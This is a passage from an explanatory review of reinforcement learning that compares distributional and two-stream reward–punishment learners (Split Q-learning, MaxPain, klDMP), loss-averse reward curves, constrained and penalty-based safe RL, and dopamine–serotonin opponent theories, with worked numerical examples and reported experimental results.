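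The recordings also show how strongly neurons respond to errors, which is not the same as how fast the brain learns from them. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* proposes that the asymmetry is in the error signal itself and arises from how neurons rescale rewards. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* gives more direct evidence about learning. In the primate anterior cingulate cortex, individual neurons differed consistently in how quickly they learned from positive and negative errors. Their value predictions also correlated with the asymmetry of their responses, but distributional learning did not explain all the differences among these neurons.

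### Two cell types in the striatum

Dopamine neurons send signals to the striatum, where two main types of cell respond to dopamine in opposite ways. D1 cells strengthen their connections mainly after positive errors, and D2 cells mainly after negative ones. *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, preprint 2024; *Nature*, 2025) tests whether this arrangement lets the striatum represent a distribution of rewards.

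They trained mice to associate odours with nothing, with exactly 4 microlitres of water, or with an equal chance of 2 or 6 microlitres. The fixed and variable rewards had the same average, so a difference in the response to their odours could reflect the spread of the reward. Each type of reward had two odours, so the researchers could separate the effect of the reward from the effect of a particular smell. The mice licked about equally in anticipation of both rewards, and their face movement, pupil size and other such measures did not reliably differ between the two either.

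Lowet and colleagues recorded 13,997 neurons from 12 mice. The largest pattern in the activity separated rewarded from unrewarded odours and accounted for about 73% of the variation between trial types. The next largest, at 10%, separated fixed from variable rewards. A program trained to tell one fixed odour from one variable odour also did better than chance on the other pair, so the activity carried some general information about reward spread. This evidence comes from patterns across many neurons, and the team found fewer individual neurons that tracked spread than they expected from responses to the odours alone.

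Their model gives D1 cells optimistic estimates and D2 cells pessimistic ones. D2 activity falls as the estimate rises, so the model represents it as a constant minus the estimate. Suppose τ is 0.75 for a D1 cell and 0.25 for a D2 cell. Their estimates settle at 5 and 3 for the variable reward, so their combined activity is the constant plus 2. Both estimates settle at 4 for the fixed reward, so the combined activity equals the constant. The model therefore predicts slightly more activity before variable rewards, which matches the recordings. A quantile version of the model predicted the same results, so these data do not show which form the brain uses.

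To test the causes, Lowet and colleagues also destroyed the dopamine input to the striatum, which disrupted information about reward distributions but left information about average reward intact. Imaging each cell type and manipulating it with light indicated that D1 cells mainly represent the upper part of the distribution and D2 cells the lower part.

This supports a role for dopamine in learning about the spread of rewards, but the interpretation is disputed. Lowet and colleagues acknowledge rival accounts of the earlier dopamine data, including some that question whether the brain encodes reward probabilities at all. It is also unclear whether the two cell types share errors. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* compares a model in which D1 and D2 estimates combine to produce one common error with another in which each type learns from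 its own. The opposition between the cells may have uses besides representing spread, such as helping an animal choose when rewards are sparse, as *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency* argues.

### Bending rewards before adding them

A designer can make losses count for more by changing the reward scale instead of the learning rates. This is useful when an agent has several objectives, such as finishing a task and avoiding damage. If the agent adds up its scores, a large gain on one objective can offset a large loss on another. At the opposite extreme, a "maximin" agent judges each option only by its worst score and ignores improvements on the other objectives.

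"Soft maximin" methods are a compromise. They pass each score x through a curve that is steep for losses and flatter for gains, and then add the results. Three such curves are:

- Exponential loss aversion (ELA): 1 − e⁻ˣ
- Split-function exponential-log loss aversion (SFELLA): ln(x + 1) for gains, and 1 − e⁻ˣ for losses and zero
- Linear-exponential loss aversion (LELA): x + 1 − e⁻ˣ

| Score | ELA | SFELLA | LELA |
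|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −19.1 | −19.1 | −22.1 |
| −1 | −1.7 | −1.7 | −2.7 |
| +1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| +3 | 0.95 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| +10 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 11.0 |

An option that scores +10 on one objective and −3 on the other has a plain sum of 7, while one that scores +1 on both has a sum of 2. SFELLA ranks the second option higher, with totals of about −16.7 for the first and +1.4 for the second. ELA and SFELLA differ mainly in how they weight gains. ELA never rises above 1, so raising an already high score adds almost nothing, while SFELLA keeps rising slowly.

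*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes another way to soften such rules. Its smooth best-case rule takes a weighted average of a policy's expected returns, with more weight on the higher ones. A smooth maximin can put more weight on the lower ones. The weights depend on how the returns compare with each other, so adding 10 to every return leaves the weights unchanged. SFELLA, by contrast, depends on where zero lies, because it treats values above zero as gains and values below zero as losses.

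In experiments with four small grid worlds, agents received one reward for the task and another for avoiding side effects. A hidden score measured what the designers wanted. In one world, the agent carried bottles to a destination and could drop them on the way. Each bottle left on the ground at the end lowered the hidden score by 50 points. In the "breakable" version, the agent could not pick up dropped bottles. In the Sokoban world, a short route to the goal pushed a box into a corner where the agent could not retrieve it. The comparison methods were a plain sum and a threshold rule, which first requires an acceptable side-effect score and only then takes the task into account. The table gives average hidden scores during 5,000 episodes of learning, over 100 repetitions.

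| World | SFELLA | ELA | Plain sum | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.5 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.0 | 16.4 | 28.8 | 27.1 |
| Doors | 4.4 | −9.3 | −0.5 | 3.9 |
| Sokoban | −10.3 | 5.3 | −15.0 | 10.8 |

SFELLA did best in two of the worlds and badly in Sokoban. Its advantage over the threshold rule was faster learning, since both reached the same final performance in every world except Sokoban. In the world with breakable bottles, the threshold rule sometimes stalled because random exploration made every action that would finish the task look too risky.

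The results also depended heavily on how the rewards were scaled. Multiplying the side-effect reward by 10 raised SFELLA's score in Sokoban to 10.9, slightly above the threshold rule's score. Multiplying it by 100 in the breakable bottles task lowered SFELLA's score to −3.5, while the plain sum scored 6.1. Because an exponential curve strongly magnifies large losses, a designer has to choose the scale of each reward carefully.

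In another experiment, agents had to balance food, drink and gold. When gold was worth 16 times its original value, SFELLA spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it, compared with 40 for an agent with an ELA-type curve, but gave up a little food and drink. Flattening gains in this way might also reduce the incentive to game any single proxy, but these experiments did not test that.

The agents in these tests averaged over possible outcomes first, then applied the curve to the resulting estimates. A gamble with equal chances of +3 and −3 on one objective therefore had an estimated value of 0, the same as a certain 0. If the agents had applied the curve to each reward before averaging, the gamble's value under SFELLA would have been about −8.9. As tested, the method discourages an agent from sacrificing one objective for another, but it does not make the agent avoid risk within an objective.

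### A distorted estimate or a different goal

Unequal learning rates and a curved reward scale can lead to the same choice for different reasons. The earlier lever pays 10 or 0 with equal chance. A learner whose negative rate is three times its positive rate values it at 2.5. Another learner has equal rates but receives the square root of each payment, so it values the lever at √10/2, about 1.58, which is the square root of 2.5. Both learners would prefer any certain payment above 2.5 to the lever.

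The two learners differ if every payment rises by 10. The learner with unequal rates now values the lever at 12.5, still 2.5 below the average, because it responds to surprises, which stay the same size when its expectations rise with the payments. The square-root learner values the lever the same as a guaranteed payment of about 14.6, only 0.4 below the average, because the square root is less curved at higher payments. Experimenters can use such shifts to find out which mechanism explains a person's caution, but they can't do so from a single gamble.

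The two learners can also differ when nothing is uncertain. Suppose one route gives a reward of 9 once and another gives 4 twice, without discounting. A learner with unequal rates eventually estimates both totals correctly and chooses 9 over 8. The square-root learner's estimates are also accurate, but it maximizes the sum of the rewards' square roots, so it compares 3 with 2 + 2 = 4 and chooses the route with the smaller total reward.

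If unequal learning rates have made a learner too cautious, a designer can set them equal and continue training. The learner's estimates will then return to each option's average reward, as long as it keeps trying the uncertain options. More training will not correct a badly chosen reward scale, because the learner is already doing what is rewarded on that scale.

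## Separate learners for reward and punishment

A learner with one value for each action assigns the same value, 0, to entering an empty room and entering a room where it gains 10 and loses 10. Learning the whole distribution of rewards doesn't distinguish the rooms if the gain and the loss always occur together, because the net reward is then always 0. If somebody later removes the source of the loss, the second room is worth 10, and a learner that had recorded gains and losses separately would have to revise only its estimate of the loss.

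A two-stream learner keeps one set of value estimates for rewards and another for punishments, and combines them when it acts. Elfwing and Seymour introduced one of these learners in their 2017 paper *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*. They note that robots usually have a single controller that treats punishments as negative rewards, while some evidence suggests that brains have a separate system for punishment. They ask whether this separation has any computational advantage.

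### Cues that cancel a reward

Separate learners may predict outcomes better. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 when it sees an apple, then nothing when it sees an apple with a wormhole. A simple predictor adds up the weights of the cues it sees. To fit both cases, it must give the apple a weight of +1 and the wormhole a weight of −1. If the agent then sees a wormhole alone, it predicts a punishment of −1, although it has never been punished.

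*Avoiding Confusion between Predictors and Inhibitors in Value Function Approximation* (Connor and Trappenberg, 2013) proposes separate predictors for reward and punishment, neither of which can output a value below 0. The agent subtracts the predicted punishment from the predicted reward. The reward predictor still gives the wormhole a weight of −1, but when the wormhole appears alone, the predictor's output is cut off at 0. The punishment predictor also outputs 0, so the agent correctly expects neither reward nor punishment.

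They tested this in a one-step simulation with no actions to choose and 50 training examples. Four cues varied in strength. One signalled reward, another cancelled that reward, a third signalled punishment and the fourth cancelled that punishment. Ordinary predictors, even those that can learn complex relationships, made large errors when a cancelling cue was stronger than the cue it cancelled, unless the training data contained many such cases. The best two-part predictor made almost no errors.

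The test favoured that predictor, because the formula that generated the outcomes had the same cut-off at 0. Connor and Trappenberg also note that two predictors without the cut-off would do about as badly as one, and that an ordinary predictor can learn the relationship from enough data. The main benefit is therefore faster learning when data are scarce.

### Split Q-learning

Split Q-learning applies the same division to choices. Lin, Cecchi and colleagues (2020), in *A Story of Two Streams*, give the agent two tables of action values, Q⁺ for rewards and Q⁻ for punishments. Each step brings a reward r⁺, which is zero or positive, and a punishment r⁻, which is zero or negative. The agent picks the action with the highest sum Q⁺ + Q⁻, apart from occasional random choices, and then updates both tables:

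Q⁺(s,a) ← λ₊Q⁺(s,a) + η[w₊r⁺ + γ max Q⁺(s′,a′) − Q⁺(s,a)]

Q⁻(s,a) ← λ₋Q⁻(s,a) + η[w₋r⁻ + γ max Q⁻(s′,a′) − Q⁻(s,a)]

The weights w₊ and w₋ scale new rewards and punishments. The decay factors λ₊ and λ₋ set how much of the old estimate the agent keeps.

Suppose an action has estimates of 6 for reward and −4 for punishment, so its total is 2. The agent takes it, receives a reward of 10 and a punishment of −2, and the episode ends. With η = 0.1 and all four parameters at 1, the estimates become 6.4 and −3.8, and the total rises to 2.6. If w₊ and λ₊ are 0.5 instead, the reward estimate becomes 0.5 × 6 + 0.1 × (5 − 6) = 2.9. The total then falls to −0.9, so the agent may avoid the action in future even though it just brought a net gain of 8.

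Lin and colleagues use that second setting in an agent they call "chronic pain". Their other agents include "addiction", which forgets punishments but not rewards, and "Parkinson's", which multiplies punishments by about 100. They stress that these settings are only rough approximations of the disorders. Besides modelling forgetting, the decay factor biases value estimates towards zero. With λ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the estimate for an action that always gives a reward of 10 settles at about 1.7. This estimate shrinks further towards zero as the learning rate falls, and the learning rate did fall in their experiments.

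With all four parameters at 1, the two updates add up to the ordinary Q-learning update, except that each table takes its own maximum over the next actions. If there is no choice of action in the next state, the split alone does not change behaviour.

#### Gambling tasks

In the first test, an agent went left or right and received rewards from a distribution with two peaks. Lin and colleagues compared the methods on 100 such problems, generated at random. Ordinary Q-learning beat the standard split version in 63 of them, although the abstract states that Split Q-learning and its variants "consistently outperform" standard methods. Ordinary Q-learning also beat each of the seven agents named after disorders or "moderate" forgetting, by margins from 72–28 to 94–6. MaxPain, the learner from Elfwing and Seymour's paper, beat Q-learning by 53 to 47.

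Small margins like that one mean little here. Lin and colleagues also tested a version of Split Q-learning that applies the weights when the agent chooses instead of when it learns. With all weights at 1, the two versions are mathematically the same, yet one beat the other 58 to 42.

The second test was the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws cards from four decks. Two decks pay 100 per card, but occasional large losses turn this into an average loss of 25 per card. The other two pay 50 per card and gain 25 on average. Over 500 draws, the best scores among the agents tested were 1,146, by the "chronic pain" agent with one set of payoffs, and 1,129, by the "Parkinson's" agent with another. In a follow-up by the same group, *Unified Models of Human Behavioral Agents in Bandits, Contextual Bandits and RL* (2020), ordinary Q-learning scored 1,086 with the first set of payoffs, while a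 different kind of two-stream learner scored 1,201. With the second set, a simple method without separate streams scored highest, at 1,198.

#### Pac-Man

The strongest results for Split Q-learning come from the video game Pac-Man. The agent received +10 for each dot it ate, +200 for catching a frightened ghost, +500 for clearing the maze, −500 for being caught and −1 for every step. In some versions, every ten games the program could set all rewards or all punishments to zero, multiply them by 100, or reverse their signs. Lin and colleagues report that Split Q-learning scored higher on average than Q-learning in all these versions and when the rules stayed the same. Separate tables plausibly help here, because a change to the punishments leaves the reward estimates intact.

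The "chronic pain" agent, in which punishment dominated, hid in a corner far from the ghosts and ignored nearby dots. This kept it alive longer, but the penalty of 1 per step gave it a very negative final score.

### MaxPain and worst-case pain

MaxPain also keeps two tables, but it treats future punishment differently. The agent splits each reward R into

r⁺ = max(R, 0) and r⁻ = min(R, 0),

so a reward of 3 becomes 3 and 0, and a reward of −3 becomes 0 and −3. If a gain and a loss arrive in the same step as one net number, this split cannot recover them, so the agent needs separate signals to tell +10 and −10 from nothing.

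The two updates are

Q⁺(s,a) ← Q⁺(s,a) + η[r⁺ + γ max Q⁺(s′,a′) − Q⁺(s,a)]

Q⁻(s,a) ← Q⁻(s,a) + η[r⁻ + γ min Q⁻(s′,a′) − Q⁻(s,a)].

Split Q-learning uses a maximum in both tables. Since punishments are negative, its pain estimates are based on the least punishment the agent could receive from the next step on. MaxPain uses a minimum, so its pain estimates are based on the most punishment the agent could receive. These worst-case estimates spread from a danger to every place from which the agent could reach it.

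These forecasts can be very large. Suppose hitting a wall carries a penalty of 0.1 and leaves the agent where it was. In the worst possible future, the agent hits the wall forever, which has a value of −1 at γ = 0.9. One step further away, the pain estimate is −0.9. A small bump can therefore count as much as a goal with a reward of +1.

To act, the agent forms one policy that seeks reward and another that avoids pain, and mixes them:

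π = m × (reward-seeking policy) + (1 − m) × (pain-avoiding policy).

The mixing weight m may be fixed, or it may change with the relative strength of the two sets of estimates. Some versions combine the values instead of the policies.

Accounts of the original MaxPain algorithm differ. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026) describes the two tables as largely independent, with a minimum over pain values. Lin and colleagues write that the algorithm selects the next action for both tables from one shared set of values. Their results for MaxPain, including its poor performance in Pac-Man, may therefore not apply to the version described here.

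#### Deep and soft versions

Deep MaxPain, from 2018, replaces the tables with neural networks so that a robot can learn from images and distance sensors. A further version, softDMP, appeared in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024). It replaces the maximum and minimum with a smoother formula:

(1/β) log Σ p(a′) exp(βQ(s′,a′)).

Here p gives every action the same probability, and β sets where the result falls between the minimum and the maximum. The result is near the maximum when β is large and positive, near the minimum when β is large and negative, and near the average when β is close to zero. If two actions have pain values of 0 and −12, the formula gives −11.3 at β = −1 and close to −6 when β is near zero.

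The 2024 paper also deals with an imbalance in the training data. An agent that avoids pain gathers little experience of it, so its pain estimates improve slowly. For each step, softDMP compares how likely the reward-seeking and pain-seeking policies were to take the chosen action. If the pain-seeking policy's share is high, softDMP puts the step in a separate store used to train the agent's pain estimates.

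#### Each policy as a prior for the other

The reward and pain estimates in these methods interact only when the agent acts. Wang and Uchibe's 2026 version, klDMP, makes them interact during learning too. It uses the same smooth formula, but p is now the policy from the other stream. When the agent updates a reward estimate, p is the pain-avoiding policy, and when it updates a pain estimate, p is the reward-seeking policy. The policies change in the same way:

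reward-seeking policy(a|s) ∝ pain-avoiding policy(a|s) × exp(βQ⁺(s,a)).

Suppose a shortcut has a reward value of 1.0, a detour has 0.9, and β is 10. If p gives both routes equal probability, the reward-seeking policy takes the shortcut 73% of the time. If the pain-avoiding policy gives the shortcut a probability of only 10%, the reward-seeking policy takes it 23% of the time. The method's name refers to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The method in effect penalizes each policy for departing from the other stream's policy, and a smaller β makes this penalty larger.

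In this method, an untrained policy may by chance strongly favour one action and suppress learning about the others. Wang and Uchibe therefore mix each p with a uniform distribution over all actions, and a parameter ε controls the uniform distribution's share.

### Tests of klDMP

Wang and Uchibe first used two grid mazes, one measuring 9 × 9 squares and the other 36 × 19 with three rooms. The agent received +1 at the goal and −0.1 for each collision. Without the uniform part, it learned too little about punishment and took risky shortcuts. With ε between 0.3 and 0.6, it learned short routes faster and kept collisions low. Separate stores for reward and pain experience also reduced collisions, compared with a single store or none. When the policies were strongly coupled, only agents with separate stores navigated reliably.

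They then simulated a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3, which used camera images and laser distance readings to navigate three mazes. It received +5 at the goal and −0.5 for a collision. They ran each of four methods five times and reported the results as graphs:

| Method | Estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | one net value | longest routes and most collisions |
| Soft Q-learning | one net value | fewer collisions, but fairly long routes |
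| softDMP | reward and pain | collisions fell quickly early on; short routes, but variable collision rates in the three-room maze |
| klDMP | reward and pain, coupled | competitive route lengths and more stable collision rates than softDMP; slightly slower at first |

The comparison between klDMP and softDMP is weak evidence for the coupling. Wang and Uchibe tuned klDMP for these experiments but reused softDMP's settings from their earlier work. The klDMP network also had extra components for its policies.

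The best settings, β = 1,000 and ε = 0.6, also made the coupling weak. If the robot had ten actions, for example, the formula would differ from an ordinary maximum by at most 0.003 at each step, while the goal was worth 5. These differences can add up along a route, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from them.

### Adding values that assume different futures

Split Q-learning and MaxPain both estimate reward as if the agent will only maximize reward from the next step on. They estimate pain as if the agent will only minimize pain, or only maximize it. The real agent has to follow a single policy, and there may be no policy that produces both the estimated reward and the estimated pain.

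Suppose action L costs nothing and leads to a room with two options. One brings +10 and −12, and the other brings nothing. The agent should choose nothing, so the true value of L is 0 (without discounting). The two kinds of learner arrive at different totals:

| Method | Reward estimate for L | Pain estimate for L | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-case pain (MaxPain) | 10 | −12 | −2 |
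| Least pain (Split Q-learning) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If the alternative to L is a certain loss of 1, an agent that adds worst-case pain chooses the loss because it values L at −2. If the alternative is a certain gain of 1, an agent that adds least pain chooses L because it values L at 10. Both choices are wrong, and more training doesn't help because each estimate is already correct for the future it assumes.

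If the agent weights and discounts both streams equally, each method can err in only one direction. Split Q-learning never underestimates the true value of the best policy, because it adds the best possible reward to the least possible pain, and no policy can do better on either. MaxPain never overestimates that value, because it adds the best possible reward to the worst possible pain, and a policy that earns the best reward suffers at most that much pain.

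Mixing the policies does not solve the problem. With equal weights, the agent enters the room half the time, because the reward-seeking policy chooses L and the pain-avoiding policy chooses the sure loss of 1. Once in the room, the agent takes the option worth −2 half the time, so L brings −1 on average, which is no better than the sure loss.

The problem also occurs when both streams carry rewards. *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2025) describes a choice between two paths that lead to different amounts of two juices. If both juices are equally important, the left path is worth 3.5 and the right path 4.5. Separate Q-learning tables give each path a total of 5, so the agent chooses between them at random.

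### Making the estimates consistent

A learner can avoid the mismatch by evaluating rewards and punishments under the policy it follows. SARSA, a variant of temporal-difference learning, does this by using the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the value of the best available action. If the agent learns to choose nothing in the room behind L, both estimates for L settle at 0.

This creates a different problem when priorities change. Mahajan and Seymour show in simulations that while an agent pursues one juice, its estimates for the other become inaccurate, because they describe an agent that isn't looking for it. The agent must relearn those estimates when the other juice becomes important again.

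Their own solution uses a smooth maximum both within each stream and to combine the streams. The combined value of an action with reward values Q₁ and Q₂ is

T log[w₁ exp(Q₁/T) + w₂ exp(Q₂/T)],

where w₁ and w₂ are the importance of each stream and T is a "temperature" that controls the smoothing. They give a theorem that the result is exactly the best value for a combined reward defined by the same formula. In a four-room maze with three goals, where the important goal changed every 1,000 episodes, this method earned more reward than the alternatives they tested.

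However, Mahajan and Seymour acknowledge that the combined reward is no longer a sum. This matters a great deal if one stream carries pain, because a smooth maximum mostly follows the larger number. With equal weights and T = 1, an outcome worth +10 in one stream and −12 in the other scores 9.3. The formula is better suited to an agent that can satisfy one need or another than to an agent that must weigh a benefit against an injury.

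Coupling the policies, as klDMP does, partly solves the problem. Suppose the pain-avoiding policy chooses the harmful option behind L only 2% of the time. The reward estimate for L falls from 10 to 0.3 at β = 0.1, but only to 6.1 at β = 1, and it stays almost at 10 at β = 1,000. Strong coupling (small β) can therefore correct much of the error, but the settings that worked best in the robot mazes would leave the error nearly unchanged.

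A learner can also add rewards and punishments together before learning, as ordinary Q-learning does. It then finds the correct value of L but keeps no separate record of gains and losses.

### The case for worst-case estimates

Supporters of separate learning can reply that correct final values are not the only aim. Wang and Uchibe argue that separate learning speeds up early learning and makes exploration safer. Every estimate is poor early in training, and a worst-case forecast lets one collision affect the agent's behaviour over a wide area. The early fall in collisions with softDMP is consistent with this explanation, which Wang and Uchibe offer only as a possibility.

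A worst-case forecast is also less wrong for an agent that makes mistakes. If the agent chooses at random in the room behind L, that room is worth −1 on average. The ordinary maximum values it at 0 because it assumes that every later choice will be the best one. An agent could therefore give worst-case pain a large weight while it explores and reduce that weight as its behaviour improves.

But pessimism about one action can lead an agent to choose a worse one. The learner that avoids L accepts a certain loss to escape a harm it could have avoided without any loss. This kind of caution protects the agent only when it has a harmless alternative.

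### Harm as a limit

Constrained Markov decision processes also keep reward and harm separate, but they do not add them. The designer defines a cost for harm and sets a limit d. The agent then looks for the policy that

maximises expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d.

Both totals describe the same policy, so the agent never combines incompatible plans. If the limit in the earlier example is 0, the agent cannot take the option with a cost of 12 or the certain loss of 1, so it correctly chooses L and then nothing. If the alternative is a certain gain of 1, it takes the gain.

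With a higher limit of d = 3, the agent may take the harmful option on a quarter of its visits, for an average reward of 2.5 and an average cost of 3. It chooses this over a certain gain of 1, although the net result is −0.5, because harm within the limit does not count against a policy. A limit therefore suits harms that the designer does not want to trade for reward, such as injuries, while a sum suits gains and losses in the same currency, such as money.

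Wang and Uchibe also note that methods with explicit constraints aim to prevent failures, often with theoretical guarantees, while reward–punishment learners learn from them. Learning from failures is reasonable for a simulated robot, which can hit a wall many times without being damaged.

A designer can also enforce safety with a single reward if the penalty is large enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calculates how large it must be. In its model, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every step. The best policy always acts safely if

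C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards, and H is the longest time that can pass between an accident becoming unavoidable and the accident itself. With rewards between −1 and +1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed about 1.21. The penalty continues forever, so the agent cannot escape a costly task by ending it early, as it could by jumping off the cliff in the earlier example.

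The designer must know the range of rewards and H to do this calculation. In *ROSARL* (2023), the agent instead estimates a suitable penalty as it learns and applies that penalty whenever it reaches an unsafe state. The tests include a grid world with lava and a simulated robot whose episode ends if it hits a hazard. The agent keeps a single net value for each action and needs no separate cost or limit, but it still has to enter the lava during training to learn to avoid it.

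## Dopamine, serotonin and opponent processes in the brain

Elfwing and Seymour's case for separate learners drew on evidence that brains have a separate system for punishment. Much of the research on such a system concerns dopamine and serotonin, two chemicals that small groups of neurons release across large parts of the brain. This research tests two claims. The first is that rewards and punishments have separate channels, so they mainly affect different cells or regions. The second, stronger claim is that these channels are opponents, so a rise in one counteracts the other's effect on learning or behaviour.

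### Dopamine and prediction errors

In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys learning that a cue came before juice. Early in training, the neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. After training, the burst came at the cue, and the neurons no longer responded to the juice. If juice did not follow the cue, the neurons paused their firing at the moment the juice was due.

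The temporal-difference error behaves in the same way. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting. Before learning, the cue has no value, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = +1. After learning, the cue has a value of 1, so its unexpected arrival produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = +1. The juice then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

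*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* lists these findings among the main support for the theory, along with a 2020 result from trials without reward feedback. When no reward arrives and γ is 1, the error is just V(s′) − V(s), the change in value from one moment to the next, and dopamine follows changes of this kind. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes imaging results that agree well with the firing data, with brief increases in dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum, after unexpected rewards.

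Recordings cannot show that dopamine causes learning. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* traces the causal evidence back to 1954, when researchers found that electrically stimulating certain brain regions reinforced behaviour. Later work showed that blocking dopamine disrupted this effect. But these early methods affected many kinds of cell, and the drugs acted too slowly to test the role of a brief dopamine burst.

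### Why a pause is a poor signal

A neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero, so a dopamine neuron can signal a worse-than-expected outcome only by dropping below its resting rate, which is already very low. Suppose a neuron fires at random moments, five times a second on average, or once every 200 milliseconds. In a 200-millisecond window, a burst could add several impulses, but a pause can remove only one on average. Such a window also contains no impulses 37% of the time by chance, so a cell with input from this neuron alone could not reliably distinguish a worse-than-expected outcome from random variation.

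Pooling the activity of a hundred such neurons would make a shared pause stand out, because together they would fire about 100 times in the same window and almost never fewer than 70 times. But Daw, Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine*, knew of no evidence that the receiving areas could detect pauses or act on them. A second system whose activity rises with bad news would avoid the need to detect pauses.

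### Other accounts of the dopamine signal

Three other accounts question what the bursts are for.

In temporal-difference learning, each cue acquires a prediction of what will follow it. In 2022, Jeong and colleagues proposed that when something important happens, animals also work backwards to learn which events tend to come before it, and that dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. The forward and backward probabilities can differ greatly. If food always follows a bell but arrives ten times as often without one, the bell is followed by food 100% of the time, but only 9% of meals come after a bell. The classic recordings do not distinguish between these theories, because both predict a burst of dopamine activity after a surprising reward and after a learned cue.

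Dopamine might also set how fast an animal learns rather than what it learns. It would then act as a learning rate, which determines only the size of a change in behaviour, and not as a prediction error, which also determines the direction. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* argues for this role. In its recordings from the nucleus accumbens of mice, the response to the cue grew steadily over 800 trials, but the response to the reward did not shrink (it went from 0.82 to 1.16 standard units, a change that could be due to chance). A simple prediction error at the time of reward should shrink as the cue comes to predict the reward, although some response could remain if mice cannot judge exactly when the reward will come.

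The third challenge is that animals can learn about events that have no value. Suppose a tone always precedes a light, and neither has ever led to food. An animal can still learn the connection, and if the light later comes to predict food, the tone will make the animal expect food too. Both cues had a value of 0 when the animal learned the connection, so there was no error in value to learn from. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors* (2025) reviews dopamine's role in this kind of learning. If dopamine responds to errors in any prediction, errors in predicting value are a special case.

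The distributional experiments showed that individual dopamine neurons differ in which rewards they signal as better than expected, whereas each of these accounts treats dopamine as one signal.

### Solomon and Corbit's after-reaction

Solomon and Corbit (1974) proposed the oldest opponent theory considered here, which concerns feelings. In their theory, a pleasant or unpleasant event sets off two processes. The first starts and stops with the event. The second has the opposite emotional sign, builds up slowly while the event continues and fades slowly after it ends. The resulting feeling is the difference between the two.

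Daw and colleagues illustrate the theory with hungry people who receive grains of breakfast cereal at random moments. The cereal is highly pleasant at first, but the pleasure declines to a lower, steady level as the opponent process builds up. When the cereal stops, the first process ends at once but the opponent process is still active, so people feel upset for a while. The disappointment is worse after a longer run of rewards. The theory also covers the relief that follows a long series of shocks, and Solomon and Corbit applied it to addictive drugs, where the after-reaction grows with repeated use.

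The theory describes how feelings change over time, but it doesn't specify which brain chemicals are involved or how an animal learns from those feelings. The slow opponent is also only one possible mechanism. Stephen Grossberg explained similar patterns with another, in which the system that registers the event adapts to it and responds less strongly.

### Daw, Kakade and Dayan's theory

The 2002 theory starts from a problem in reinforcement learning and arrives at a similar pattern. In a task that never ends, the sum of future rewards can grow without limit. Discounting is one solution. Another is to count only how far each reward exceeds the long-run average, r̄. The prediction error then becomes

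δ = r − r̄ + V(s′) − V(s),

and the learner updates its estimate of the average separately:

r̄ ← ωr + (1 − ω)r̄,

where ω is a small learning rate. The average acts as a baseline, so subtracting it does not change which action is best. Daw and colleagues propose that slow changes in serotonin carry r̄ and that fast changes in dopamine carry the rest.

Suppose ω = 0.1 and rewards of 1 arrive on each of 20 steps and then stop. No cue signals the rewards, so the two value terms cancel.

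| Step | Reward | Average r̄ | Error δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | +0.90 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.41 | +0.59 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.88 | +0.12 |
| 21 | 0 | 0.79 | −0.79 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.31 | −0.31 |

If we treat δ as a rough measure of feeling, as Daw and colleagues do, the numbers reproduce the early pleasure, the decline and the disappointment afterwards. If the rewards stop after five steps, the first error after they stop is only −0.37, so a longer run also gives a stronger after-reaction. But a long break between exposures lets r̄ fall back to zero, so the next session starts exactly like the first, whereas in Solomon and Corbit's theory the after-reaction gets stronger from one exposure to the next.

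Punishment adds two more terms. Write a for an aversive event, counted as a positive quantity, and ā for its long-run average. The fast part of the error is

δₚ = r − a + V(s′) − V(s),

and the full error is δₚ − r̄ + ā. Daw and colleagues split it between the two chemicals:

dopamine = α[δₚ]⁺ − (1 − α)[δₚ]⁻ + ā

serotonin = α[δₚ]⁻ − (1 − α)[δₚ]⁺ + r̄.

Here [δₚ]⁺ is the size of the error when it is positive, [δₚ]⁻ is its size when it is negative, and each is 0 otherwise. Dopamine minus serotonin always equals the full error. With α = 0.8 and the averages left out, an unexpected reward of 1 raises dopamine by 0.8 and lowers serotonin by 0.2. If an expected reward of 1 fails to arrive, dopamine falls by 0.2 and serotonin rises by 0.8. With α = 1, dopamine would never pause, which contradicts the recordings.

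Daw and colleagues assign the slow average-reward term to serotonin and the slow average-punishment term to dopamine. They chose this less obvious arrangement partly because chemical sampling had shown raised dopamine in animals that received shocks. Their theory predicts that a single shock briefly lowers dopamine, if it has any fast effect, while a long series of shocks slowly raises it.

The researchers who proposed the fast serotonin signal acknowledged that it was speculative. Drug studies had shown that raising serotonin suppresses the feeding and reward-seeking that dopamine promotes. But chemical sampling had not detected a brief serotonin response to punishment, and recordings from serotonin neurons showed only a few hints of one. Some experiments even found that more serotonin in the nucleus accumbens increased dopamine there.

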